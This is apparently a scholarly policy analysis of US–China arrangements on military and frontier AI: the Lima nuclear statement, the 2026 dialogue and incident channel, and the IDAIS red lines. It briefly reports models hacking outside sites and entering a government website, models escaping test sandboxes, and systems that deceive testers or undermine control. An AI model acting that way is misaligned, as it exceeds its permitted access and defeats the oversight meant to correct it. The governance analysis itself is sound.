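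American officials kept raising the issue, and in May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly invited China and Russia to match the three-power commitment. According to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*, he said such a statement would be "very welcome in a P5 context". The P5 are the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Fox News' *State Department wants China, Russia to declare AI won't control nuclear weapons* quotes Dean as saying, "We would never defer a decision on nuclear employment to AI."

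In September a summit on military AI in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" with wording close to that of 2022. AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign. About 60 of the roughly 100 countries present endorsed it, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment*. Two months later Xi accepted the sentence in Lima. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that this was the first time China had made such a statement.

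In between, on 24 October, the Biden administration had written the principle into its own rules. *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang 2024) describes a framework that forbids US agencies to use AI to take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions and allows no waivers. The four texts differ considerably in scope.

| Text | Who adopted it | What humans must control |
|---|---|---|
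| Working paper, July 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a decision on nuclear use |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | About 60 states, not including China | Actions concerning nuclear use |
| US framework, October 2024 | United States alone | Every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
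| Lima statement, November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

China accepted the narrowest version of the statement. Reporters asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul, and he replied only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one. China may have accepted the Lima sentence because it drops the words about "informing and executing", which would have applied to the internal workings of China's nuclear forces. Another possible reason is that China negotiated the Lima text as one of two equals, whereas in Seoul it would have been endorsing a formula that three Western powers had already adopted. Beijing did give some ground on vocabulary, since the spokesperson's summary calls for a "responsible attitude" to military AI and Zhao had said China avoids the word "responsible".

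Some reports made the statement sound broader than it was. Liang, citing Bloomberg, wrote that the two presidents "renewed their commitment" to keeping a human in the loop, but the commitment was new for China, and neither government's text uses the phrase "in the loop". Reuters' headline, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), refers to control of the weapons themselves, though the article's first paragraph correctly limits this to decisions about their use.

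### What the sentence leaves open

Neither government defined human control. A president might have six minutes to respond to an alert that software rates as 97 per cent likely to be genuine, with one recommended response displayed. If the president approves that response, a human has made the decision, which satisfies the Lima sentence, but the president has controlled very little. *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* deals with part of this problem in a separate clause, on giving leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a policy article, proposes five principles for AI in nuclear forces, beginning with "meaningful human control" in nuclear decision-making. "Meaningful" is also hard to define, but it at least rules out a person who only presses the button.

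The Lima sentence also doesn't specify when a human must make the decision. A leader could order in peacetime that a system launch missiles automatically if an enemy destroys the capital. A human would then have made the decision, perhaps years before the launch. A defender of such a system could argue that it complies with the sentence, and nothing in the readouts would settle the argument.

A more practical question is whether AI may supply the warnings and options that a human uses to decide. The US Defense Department is already moving in that direction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the department's strategy for connecting forces on land, at sea, in the air and elsewhere. The strategy has three parts, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to "make sense", where it sorts and analyses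 incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same system.

Using AI in nuclear command and control could make nuclear war less likely or more likely. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* summarises expert views that better early warning and more consistent tracking of an adversary's forces could steady a crisis, and that less direct human involvement could make one more dangerous. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. Such an error would do its damage before the human decision that the Lima sentence protects.

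The 2022 formula covers this earlier stage, since it requires human control of the actions critical to "informing" a decision, but it still allows some use of AI. The American framework of October 2024, which repeats the formula, permits intelligence reports based solely on AI output as long as the reader gets a sufficient warning. The Lima sentence sets no requirements for the information that reaches the decision-maker or for what happens after the order goes out.

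Nobody is responsible for checking compliance. The readouts mention no inspections, exchange of data or point of contact, and the verification methods in treaty proposals would be hard to apply to this rule because software can change without any outward sign. The presidents also did not say what would follow a breach, and without a definition of human control, the two sides might not agree that one had occurred. Each would remain free to respond by protesting, doing nothing or automating more of its own forces.

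### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

Trump's administration reported a broader understanding two years later. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying the presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred name for AI.

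Bessent first described the scope as "any military decisions", then as "major military actions", and later as launching a "major military operation". The first is much broader, since a drone choosing one target is carrying out a military decision, but few people would call that a major operation. He also spoke of humans being "involved", which is weaker than the human control affirmed in Lima. An officer who watches a screen while software runs an attack is arguably involved without being in control. As Bessent tells it, the Shenzhen understanding covers many more weapons than the Lima statement and may require less human control.

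China's account differs. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It does not mention military decisions or report that Trump agreed. The only explicit agreement it reports between the two sides is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. Xi had already used the phrase "under human control" about AI at the White House in September, when Trump was resisting curbs on the technology, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

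Bessent may still be right, since China's first account of the Lima meeting also omitted military AI, which its second account included. But in Lima both governments published the same sentence, whereas the evidence for Shenzhen is a cabinet member's description of what he considered one of the trip's main achievements. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds in its headline that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. Until Beijing confirms the understanding, it is better described as an American claim about a joint position. The two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December, which would give them a chance to put it in writing.

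Bessent's remarks bear on the question that Sullivan could not answer in 2024. Using a nuclear weapon is a major military action, so a government that wants humans involved in every such action has not abandoned the principle affirmed in Lima, whatever it thinks of the administration that negotiated it.

### Concert or parallel restraint?

Under the Lima statement, each president still decides alone whether to use his country's nuclear weapons. The two presidents agreed on the wording but set no procedure for interpreting, extending or withdrawing it, so they have no further decisions to make together. They hold nothing jointly, and no one enforces the principle of human control against either power or anyone else. Third states have no vote and no new duty, and the presidents did not ask them to adopt the principle. The statement therefore establishes neither a condominium nor a directorate.

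The way the statement came about is one argument for calling it a concert. The two governments had met in Geneva in May, negotiated a text and published matching versions. Sullivan called the result an agreement, and the Chinese spokesperson called it a common understanding. The statement sets out a norm, or shared standard of proper conduct, which Sullivan tied to what "responsible nuclear powers" owe the world. Great powers that define responsible behaviour together and then hold themselves to it are doing much of what Hedley Bull meant by managing their relations in the interest of order. In the same readout, both leaders also called for continued use of diplomatic and military channels, so the statement had some connection to regular consultation.

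Almost none of this consultation concerned AI. aisafetychina reports that after the single meeting in Geneva, the two sides held no formal talks on AI risks until they agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. The Lima statement created no duty to talk, whereas even the 1973 agreement between Nixon and Brezhnev, a weak concert, required urgent consultations when nuclear war threatened. If an American satellite operator had suspected in 2025 that China had automated part of its launch system, nothing in the Lima text would have obliged Beijing to discuss it. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed on in September 2026 might be used to raise such a suspicion, but it came almost two years after the Lima statement and under a separate agreement.

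The statement also involved little restraint of the kind Robert Jervis had in mind, because neither power appears to have given anything up. The United States had already made a stricter commitment in 2022, and Sullivan did not believe that either country was about to automate its launch decisions. If faster machines later gave one side a real military advantage and its government held back because of what its president had affirmed, that would be better evidence of a concert than anything that happened in 2024.

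The text therefore supports the label "parallel restraint". Each state keeps humans in charge of its own nuclear decisions, by its own rules, and would presumably continue if the other stopped. The label slightly overstates the similarity, because the two governments have not defined human control and may be limiting themselves in different ways. They cooperated to agree on the wording, which may have been hard after China's refusal in Seoul, but each still carries out its restraint separately.

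Shenzhen would not change the classification. If Bessent's account is accurate, the parallel promise now extends to major military actions, but still without a shared decision or anyone to enforce it. Xi's call for "communication and coordination" is closer to the language of a concert, although it was a request and concerned AI safety in general.

### Sun Chenghao's proposal

Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls the sentence a "clear red line" in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) and proposes deepening it and bringing in more states. The description is too strong, because the sentence sets out what humans must do without prohibiting any specific AI capability. But the proposals address several of the gaps.

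To deepen the principle, the two governments would break down nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios into steps, from deployment to the final decision, and identify the risk AI brings at each step. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic, and wants both sides to consider the benefits of AI there as well. They would then look for "mutually acceptable red lines", which would begin to answer the question about warnings and options. If the two governments met regularly to settle these lines by consensus, and then observed them, the arrangement would become a concert, even if each still inspected only itself.

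Sun is cautious about how soon this could happen, because nuclear forces are too sensitive for much openness in the near term, verification is difficult and trust is low. On military matters, Sun advises the two countries to develop their agreement on principles before starting substantive talks. This advice conflicts somewhat with the step-by-step assessment, which would require each side to reveal something about how its command system works. Sun partly addresses the conflict by proposing Track II dialogues, where scholars and retired officers can discuss risks without disclosing anything on their governments' behalf. Sun would also use these dialogues to discuss extending human control to other strategic systems with "high deterrence potential", because nobody has yet defined which systems those are.

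Washington and Beijing would encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle as well. Britain and France accepted a stricter formula in 2022, so signing the Lima sentence in its place would lower their own standard. Only Russia would be a real addition. Persuading China and Russia to accept the 2022 wording would arguably be worth more than having Britain and France accept the weaker 2024 wording.

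Separate statements by the five recognised nuclear powers would still be parallel restraint, with more participants. The five would be acting as a concert if they met regularly to review the principle and agreed on what it permits. They could do this through the P5 process, their existing forum for discussion, which China began coordinating in September 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2024). Such a concert would be sturdier than one two powers could form, because it would have the outside parties that Jervis found missing from a concert of two.

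Sun's last step is for the United States and China to jointly promote statements at the United Nations on human control and on the responsible use of military AI. Every state could vote on a General Assembly resolution, but it would bind none of them, so it would add legitimacy to the norm without creating joint rule. Most members have no nuclear weapons and would have nothing to change. The resolution would put some pressure on the nuclear-armed states outside the five: India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, and if they agreed on a rule among themselves and then used the Council to impose it on the other four, they would be acting as a directorate. Sun does not propose this, and writes that US–China cooperation on AI is not meant to build a "G2", a world run by two powers. The proposal is consistent with that, because it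 relies on encouragement and joint statements and contains no penalty for a state that declines.

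## The government dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on two procedures for raising concerns about each other's AI, a recurring dialogue and a channel for telling each other about incidents. The Lima statement had given them no such procedure.

### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former officials expected the talks to give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The talks would be worth holding for that insight even if they produced no agreement.

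In July OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a US think tank, describes the positions that followed. The American side wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that American and Chinese AI companies should "police themselves". A post from CCTV, China's state broadcaster, set two conditions: negotiators should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and Washington should first prove that any rules would bind American companies equally.

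The first talks took place in New York on the weekend before Xi's state visit, alongside an eighth round of trade consultations. Zhang (2026), in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, described them as candid, in-depth and constructive, which are stock terms that reveal little. A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry placed the AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent, on the American side, concentrated on creating the incident channel.

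The link to trade is a change from the 2024 Geneva talks, in which China's foreign ministry and the US State Department took part. It makes frequent meetings likely while the trade talks continue. But it also makes officials who are bargaining over tariffs responsible for AI safety, so either side could withhold cooperation on safety to gain concessions elsewhere. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

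Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic of discussion, then added, "I want to leave it exactly where it is. That is China's position also." Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the post. Trump's account of China's position is doubtful, since Xi urged safeguards at the White House the same day.

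### What each government published

The White House released its fact sheet late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines of both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
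| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The two agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The two agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

Apart from these details the sentences match almost word for word, so the two sides probably negotiated them together.

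The two governments' accounts differ most visibly in what they call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" rather than "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Beijing still used "AI" in its published account. In a later report on the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua used "super intelligence" for Trump's remarks and "artificial intelligence" for Xi's.

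Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans. If the word has that meaning in the American text, the channel might not cover incidents with ordinary AI systems. Trump uses the term for the whole technology, so the two governments very likely mean the same thing. Still, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could exploit the difference in wording.

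The other differences are smaller. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The White House wrote as if the dialogue already existed, perhaps because officials had met the weekend before, but neither government wrote that the channel did.

### Alerts, testing and the November session

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. The channel would let each government alert the other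 directly to serious incidents.

He also told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. He was describing American expectations, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary listed neither testing nor human control as a topic.

Several things that would determine how the channel works are not public:

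- **Who staffs it.** A technical agency could ask useful questions about a faulty model. A leader's office could act faster but might understand less.
- **What triggers an alert.** The governments have given no threshold for a "serious" incident. It could be any intrusion by an AI system into a foreign network, or only one that causes damage.
- **What an alert must contain.** A bare warning that something has gone wrong is much less useful than the name of the model and the addresses it is using.
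- **What must follow.** Neither government has said whether the recipient must reply, or whether the sender must shut the system down.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue met again in November. EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date as of 17 November, the day before the Asia-Pacific summit opened in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the Trump–Xi meeting at the summit would advance the dialogue, so the two sides may count that meeting, which lasted about an hour, as the promised exchange. Xinhua's report of the meeting does not mention a session of the AI dialogue, and there seems to be no public record of a separate session as of early December.

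The leaders' meeting produced little on AI that both sides have confirmed. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimum guardrails would be good but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Neither Trump nor Bessent, who reported the understanding on military decisions, announced that the incident channel had begun operating.

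### The hotline of 1963

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was a pair of teleprinter terminals. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set it up, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when some messages between the two leaders had taken hours to arrive. The main line ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link as a backup. Each government operated the equipment on its own territory and promised to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader.

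A hotline lets one government explain its actions before the other has to guess. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off from a carrier in the Mediterranean. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going only to investigate. The Soviet leaders did not have to approve the flight or believe the message. An AI channel likewise requires no joint decision, because each government decides for itself whether to send a message and how to respond to one.

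The 1963 agreement also did not oblige either side to send anything. In 1971, Washington and Moscow promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The AI channel is also meant for reporting incidents, but the governments have published no definition of an incident and no duty to report one.

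If a model escaped from an American company's test environment and entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese security officials would see an intrusion from American addresses. A quick message saying that the company had lost control of a model, with a list of the addresses it was using, could keep them from treating the intrusion as a state attack. Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes. In LaRoche's view, the two governments have yet to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report and on what a government should do when it receives a report.

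An AI incident channel also faces problems that the nuclear hotline did not. A government normally knows where its own missiles are, but a private company will probably be the first to learn that a model has escaped, and it may take days to notice and longer to report it. A state could launch a cyberattack and then falsely claim it was an accident. The recipient would need evidence such as technical logs, which the sender might refuse to hand over because they reveal how its best models work.

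### What analysts asked for

The Center for American Progress published its report shortly before the September talks. The report focused mainly on loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The center wanted the two governments to discuss "pacing the frontier", or moderating how fast companies develop more capable models. The phrase came from an open letter by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed. The letter did not specify a method of pacing.

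The think tank argued that such talks require self-interest, not trust. China's Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The party probably believes that it has Chinese companies under control and worries more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, Beijing has a selfish reason to ask how Washington plans to prevent that. This guess about the party's thinking is plausible and rests mostly on Xi's public remarks about keeping AI under human control.

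The report made five requests, and the two governments have publicly met only part of the list.

| Request | Public result by early December 2026 | Would it move the two towards a concert? |
|---|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | The governments agreed to create a channel | Not by itself, since each side decides alone whether to use it |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" that would require pacing | None | Yes, because they would settle by consensus which dangers call for restraint |
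| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A general dialogue, with one more exchange promised for November | Yes, if it met regularly and tried to reach agreement |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None | Only slightly, since each country would publish its own research |
| A statement by both presidents on loss of control and talks about pacing | None | Yes, if the promised talks followed |

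(Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend.)

The shared definition would matter most, because it would give the channel a threshold and meet the first of CCTV's two conditions. It would be hard to negotiate because, as the report concedes, people in China define "loss of control" in many ways. CCTV's second condition was public rules and outside audits for American companies. The report calls this condition mostly met, which is too optimistic. When the report came out, the federal framework for testing models was still secret, and the audits it cites were not due to begin until 2028, and only under Illinois state law.

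On 8 September, Bessent had already rejected a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". This is the fear of being cheated that Jervis's model describes. Because his reason was China's behaviour, the Center for American Progress conceded that Chinese cooperation might change his mind. But Beijing could make the same objection about the United States, and someone would have to offer restraint first or find a way to verify it.

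Experts at a Brookings Institution discussion on 6 October made more modest proposals. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested "selective sharing", starting with limited and even publicly available information about incidents. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another US think tank, wanted technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build isolated test environments (sandboxes) that models cannot escape. Neither proposal would require either government to accept a binding limit. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, did not think arms control was a suitable framework yet, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data.

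These exchanges could make both countries safer without turning into a concert. Each side could choose to improve its own practice, for example if American engineers explained how they contain a model and Chinese engineers copied the method. Two other hopes expressed at Brookings went further. One was to turn the talks into a "structured ongoing dialogue", which would supply the regular consultation that a concert needs. The other was to create a way to communicate about incidents that cross borders. Chan thought both were feasible in November.

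### Is this the start of a concert?

Under the published terms, each government decides which incidents to report and how much to reveal. The dialogue needs no decision rule because its stated purpose is to exchange views, which requires no agreement. The two countries would share a line of communication and a plan to meet. Neither has accepted a penalty for not reporting incidents or threatened anyone else with one.

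Third states have no seat in the dialogue and no new duties under it, though some have an obvious interest in it. OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. Even if the incident channel had existed then, the published texts would not have entitled Australia to a warning. When a reporter asked on 28 September whether the dialogue would be enough for global governance, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue it but regarded the UN as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

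The arrangement is therefore none of the three models. Nor is it parallel restraint, because neither government has promised to limit anything.

The case for calling the dialogue and incident channel an early concert rests on the wider relationship. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December, which is unusually often for leaders of rival powers. They also agreed to a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces and, in Shenzhen, to an action plan for the relationship. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, calls this an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Vladimir Putin joined the two leaders for a separate meeting on 19 November, which produced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to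 Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). A third power could supply the outside pressure that a concert of two lacks, though those agreements were not about AI.

A concert also requires restraint, and there is little sign of it on AI. Trump refused new limits in September. His remark about minimum guardrails two months later was a shift in tone. But according to BigGo Finance, he also said in Shenzhen that same day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

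Three days before that meeting, on the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that the rule requires suppliers to get a licence for large data centres anywhere in the world that rent computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires exporters to get one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, wrote that the rule took effect immediately, but Stan wrote that it would take effect on official publication and that existing suppliers would have 90 days to get a licence.

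The rule puts pressure on five third states, but it does not make the United States and China a directorate, because the United States wrote it to restrain China. The department said that the Treasury, which also leads the AI dialogue with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. He has a point in separating safety from competition, because the members of the Concert of Europe also remained rivals, and Washington still lets China buy one advanced chip, Nvidia's H200, under licence.

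But the separation is difficult to maintain for frontier models. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of undermining the ability of companies based in countries of concern to train advanced models with American chips. That aim treats China's progress itself as a security threat, which makes it harder to agree on the distinction between threats and competition that CCTV asked for. The rule also doesn't fit the concert model, in which members restrain themselves rather than their rivals.

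On AI, the two governments have begun the consultation that a concert needs, but have not yet shown the consensus on limits or the self-restraint it also needs. If they defined the minimum guardrails in Miami and agreed to change them only together, this classification would have to be revised. The consultation may also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Ng reports that Trump, in his opening remarks in Shenzhen, told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

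## Statements from unofficial scientific and policy dialogues

The government dialogue of 2026 began without any agreed limits on AI. Scientists from China and Western countries had been signing proposals for such limits since October 2023, through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Some clauses would have each government regulate only its own companies. Other clauses would need an international body, or would shut countries with weak rules out of global markets.

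### How the dialogues work

Participants in a Track II dialogue may have close contacts in government, but they speak for themselves. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advise organisers to run such meetings as a joint search for answers rather than as negotiations, and to keep confidential who said what. They suggest a fairly neutral place, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and smaller working groups when the main group is deadlocked. They also think a published readout can be useful. American and Chinese developers might each neglect safety because they expect the other to, and a text signed by experts from both countries is evidence against that expectation.

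Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer ties to their government than American participants have to theirs. Soviet scientists were in a similar position at the Pugwash conferences during the Cold War. Such ties may limit what Chinese participants can say, but they also make a Chinese signature somewhat better evidence of what Beijing will tolerate. The guide is partly the organisers' own work, since its co-author Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS.

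Some statements reach governments because the organisers arrange meetings with officials. In Beijing in 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers mention no similar session with American officials in their accounts of the first four meetings.

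Other statements can reach governments through the people who sign them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked institute that tests AI models and helps to set standards, among those who signed in Shanghai in 2025. An executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, signed in Venice in 2024, although Track II dialogues usually involve people outside government.

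### From registration to red lines

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. The full statement is in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), released by CHAI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The signatories wanted governments to monitor large data centres, make frontier developers undergo independent audits, and require registration of every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. If a system crossed a red line, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy immediately.

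No government could carry out that last rule alone. The US government, for example, could not switch off copies of an American model running on servers in Shanghai. The signatories wrote that governments should cooperate to create and preserve the capacity for shutdown, but they did not say that China would have to act on an American finding that the model had crossed a line. They also proposed an "international coordination process" but did not describe it.

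The Oxford statement did not specify the red lines. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists specified five and expected to add more. Each contains a word whose interpretation could determine a regulator's decision.

| Red line | What it covers | Word to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Exact copies, and new systems of similar or greater ability | "explicit" human approval |
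| Power seeking | Actions that increase the system's own power and influence | "unduly" |
| Weapons | Help with designing weapons of mass destruction, and breaches of the biological or chemical weapons conventions | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks that the system carries out autonomously | "serious" financial losses or equivalent harm |
| Deception | Misleading designers or regulators about the other four | "consistently" |

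The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a developer could cross one before its model had harmed anyone. IDAIS would require developers to show by rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems would not cross the lines. National regulators would apply "globally aligned requirements". Two governments that each banned the same five things at home would be practising parallel restraint. They might also interpret "unduly" or "substantially" differently, and nobody would have the authority to decide which interpretation was right.

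### Emergency plans and safety cases

In Venice, in September 2024, the scientists turned to enforcement. The plan in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) starts with national authorities that can detect and respond to AI incidents on their own territory. Under emergency preparedness agreements, these authorities would meet and commit to:

- registering advanced models and disclosing information about them
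- reporting incidents
- setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger a response
- preparing contingency plans

The signatories proposed an international body to bring the authorities together. Its role would go beyond a secretariat's, because it would "ensure" that states adopted a minimum set of these measures. Over time, it could also set standards for checking that each state enforced its own rules. The signatories did not specify the body's members or voting rule.

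Alongside the emergency agreements, the scientists proposed a safety assurance framework, under which a model's abilities would determine how strictly a national authority treated it.

1. Testers compare the model with early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which it may be close to a red line.
2. If the model falls below the thresholds, limited testing is enough.
3. If it exceeds one, the developer must submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. The state may also forbid further training or release until independent experts approve the case.
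4. Monitoring continues after release. Automatic checks could safely shut the model down if somebody used it outside the conditions that the safety case covered.

National governments would keep authority at every step. They would try to make their frameworks compatible enough for mutual recognition, so that a safety case that satisfied Singapore's authority might also be accepted in Canada. Governments would then rely on each other's judgement, but none could veto another's decisions.

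The signatories conceded that the science needed to control very advanced systems does not exist yet. So for a time, nobody might be able to write a convincing safety case for the most capable models, and a strict regulator would have to block those models. Each government would be tempted to be lenient in case the others were.

### Market access as a penalty

The scientists proposed using trade to counter that temptation. The Beijing statement had already linked global market access to an international audit of each country's rules. In Venice, the scientists cited market access as one example of the incentives and penalties states could use to enforce the framework "mutually".

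How well the threat works depends on what a government stands to lose. Let $c$ be the cost to a country of enforcing the standard, and $m$ the value of the foreign sales that its AI companies would lose if it did not. A government that cared only about money would comply if

$$m > c.$$

For a small country whose AI companies depend on exports, $m$ may be most of the industry. The United States and China have large home markets and already restrict AI trade with each other, so each would lose less if it were excluded from the other's market. The rule would probably burden third states most, even if it formally applied equally to all states.

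Controlling market access also does nothing against some of the dangers that worried the signatories, because developers who release models as free downloads and armies that build AI for their own use don't need a market.

The right label depends on who writes the standard, which neither statement specifies. If the United States and China wrote it, the penalty would make them a directorate. But the word "mutually" suggests a wider institution whose members, including the two powers, would all face the same audit.

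### Shanghai and London

When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. Their earlier statements had treated the risks largely as future ones, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out. Concordia AI is a Chinese AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement.

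The scientists also changed the red lines, which would now be verifiable and would concern behaviour, meaning actions that an AI system must never take. An inspector can look for an action in a system's records, but proving that a system lacks an ability is much harder. However, the meeting was about deception, and a deceptive system might behave well whenever it recognised a test. The scientists therefore also called for research into systems that are safe by design. As in Venice, they wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Neither the organisers' summary of the Shanghai proposals nor Concordia AI's mentions a trade penalty.

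The London meeting in April 2026 focused more on malicious use of AI than on loss of control over it. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected that within a year people with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They wanted these levels set in a "legal compact" because they considered voluntary commitments insufficient. They also wanted governments to coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material to guard against biological attacks.

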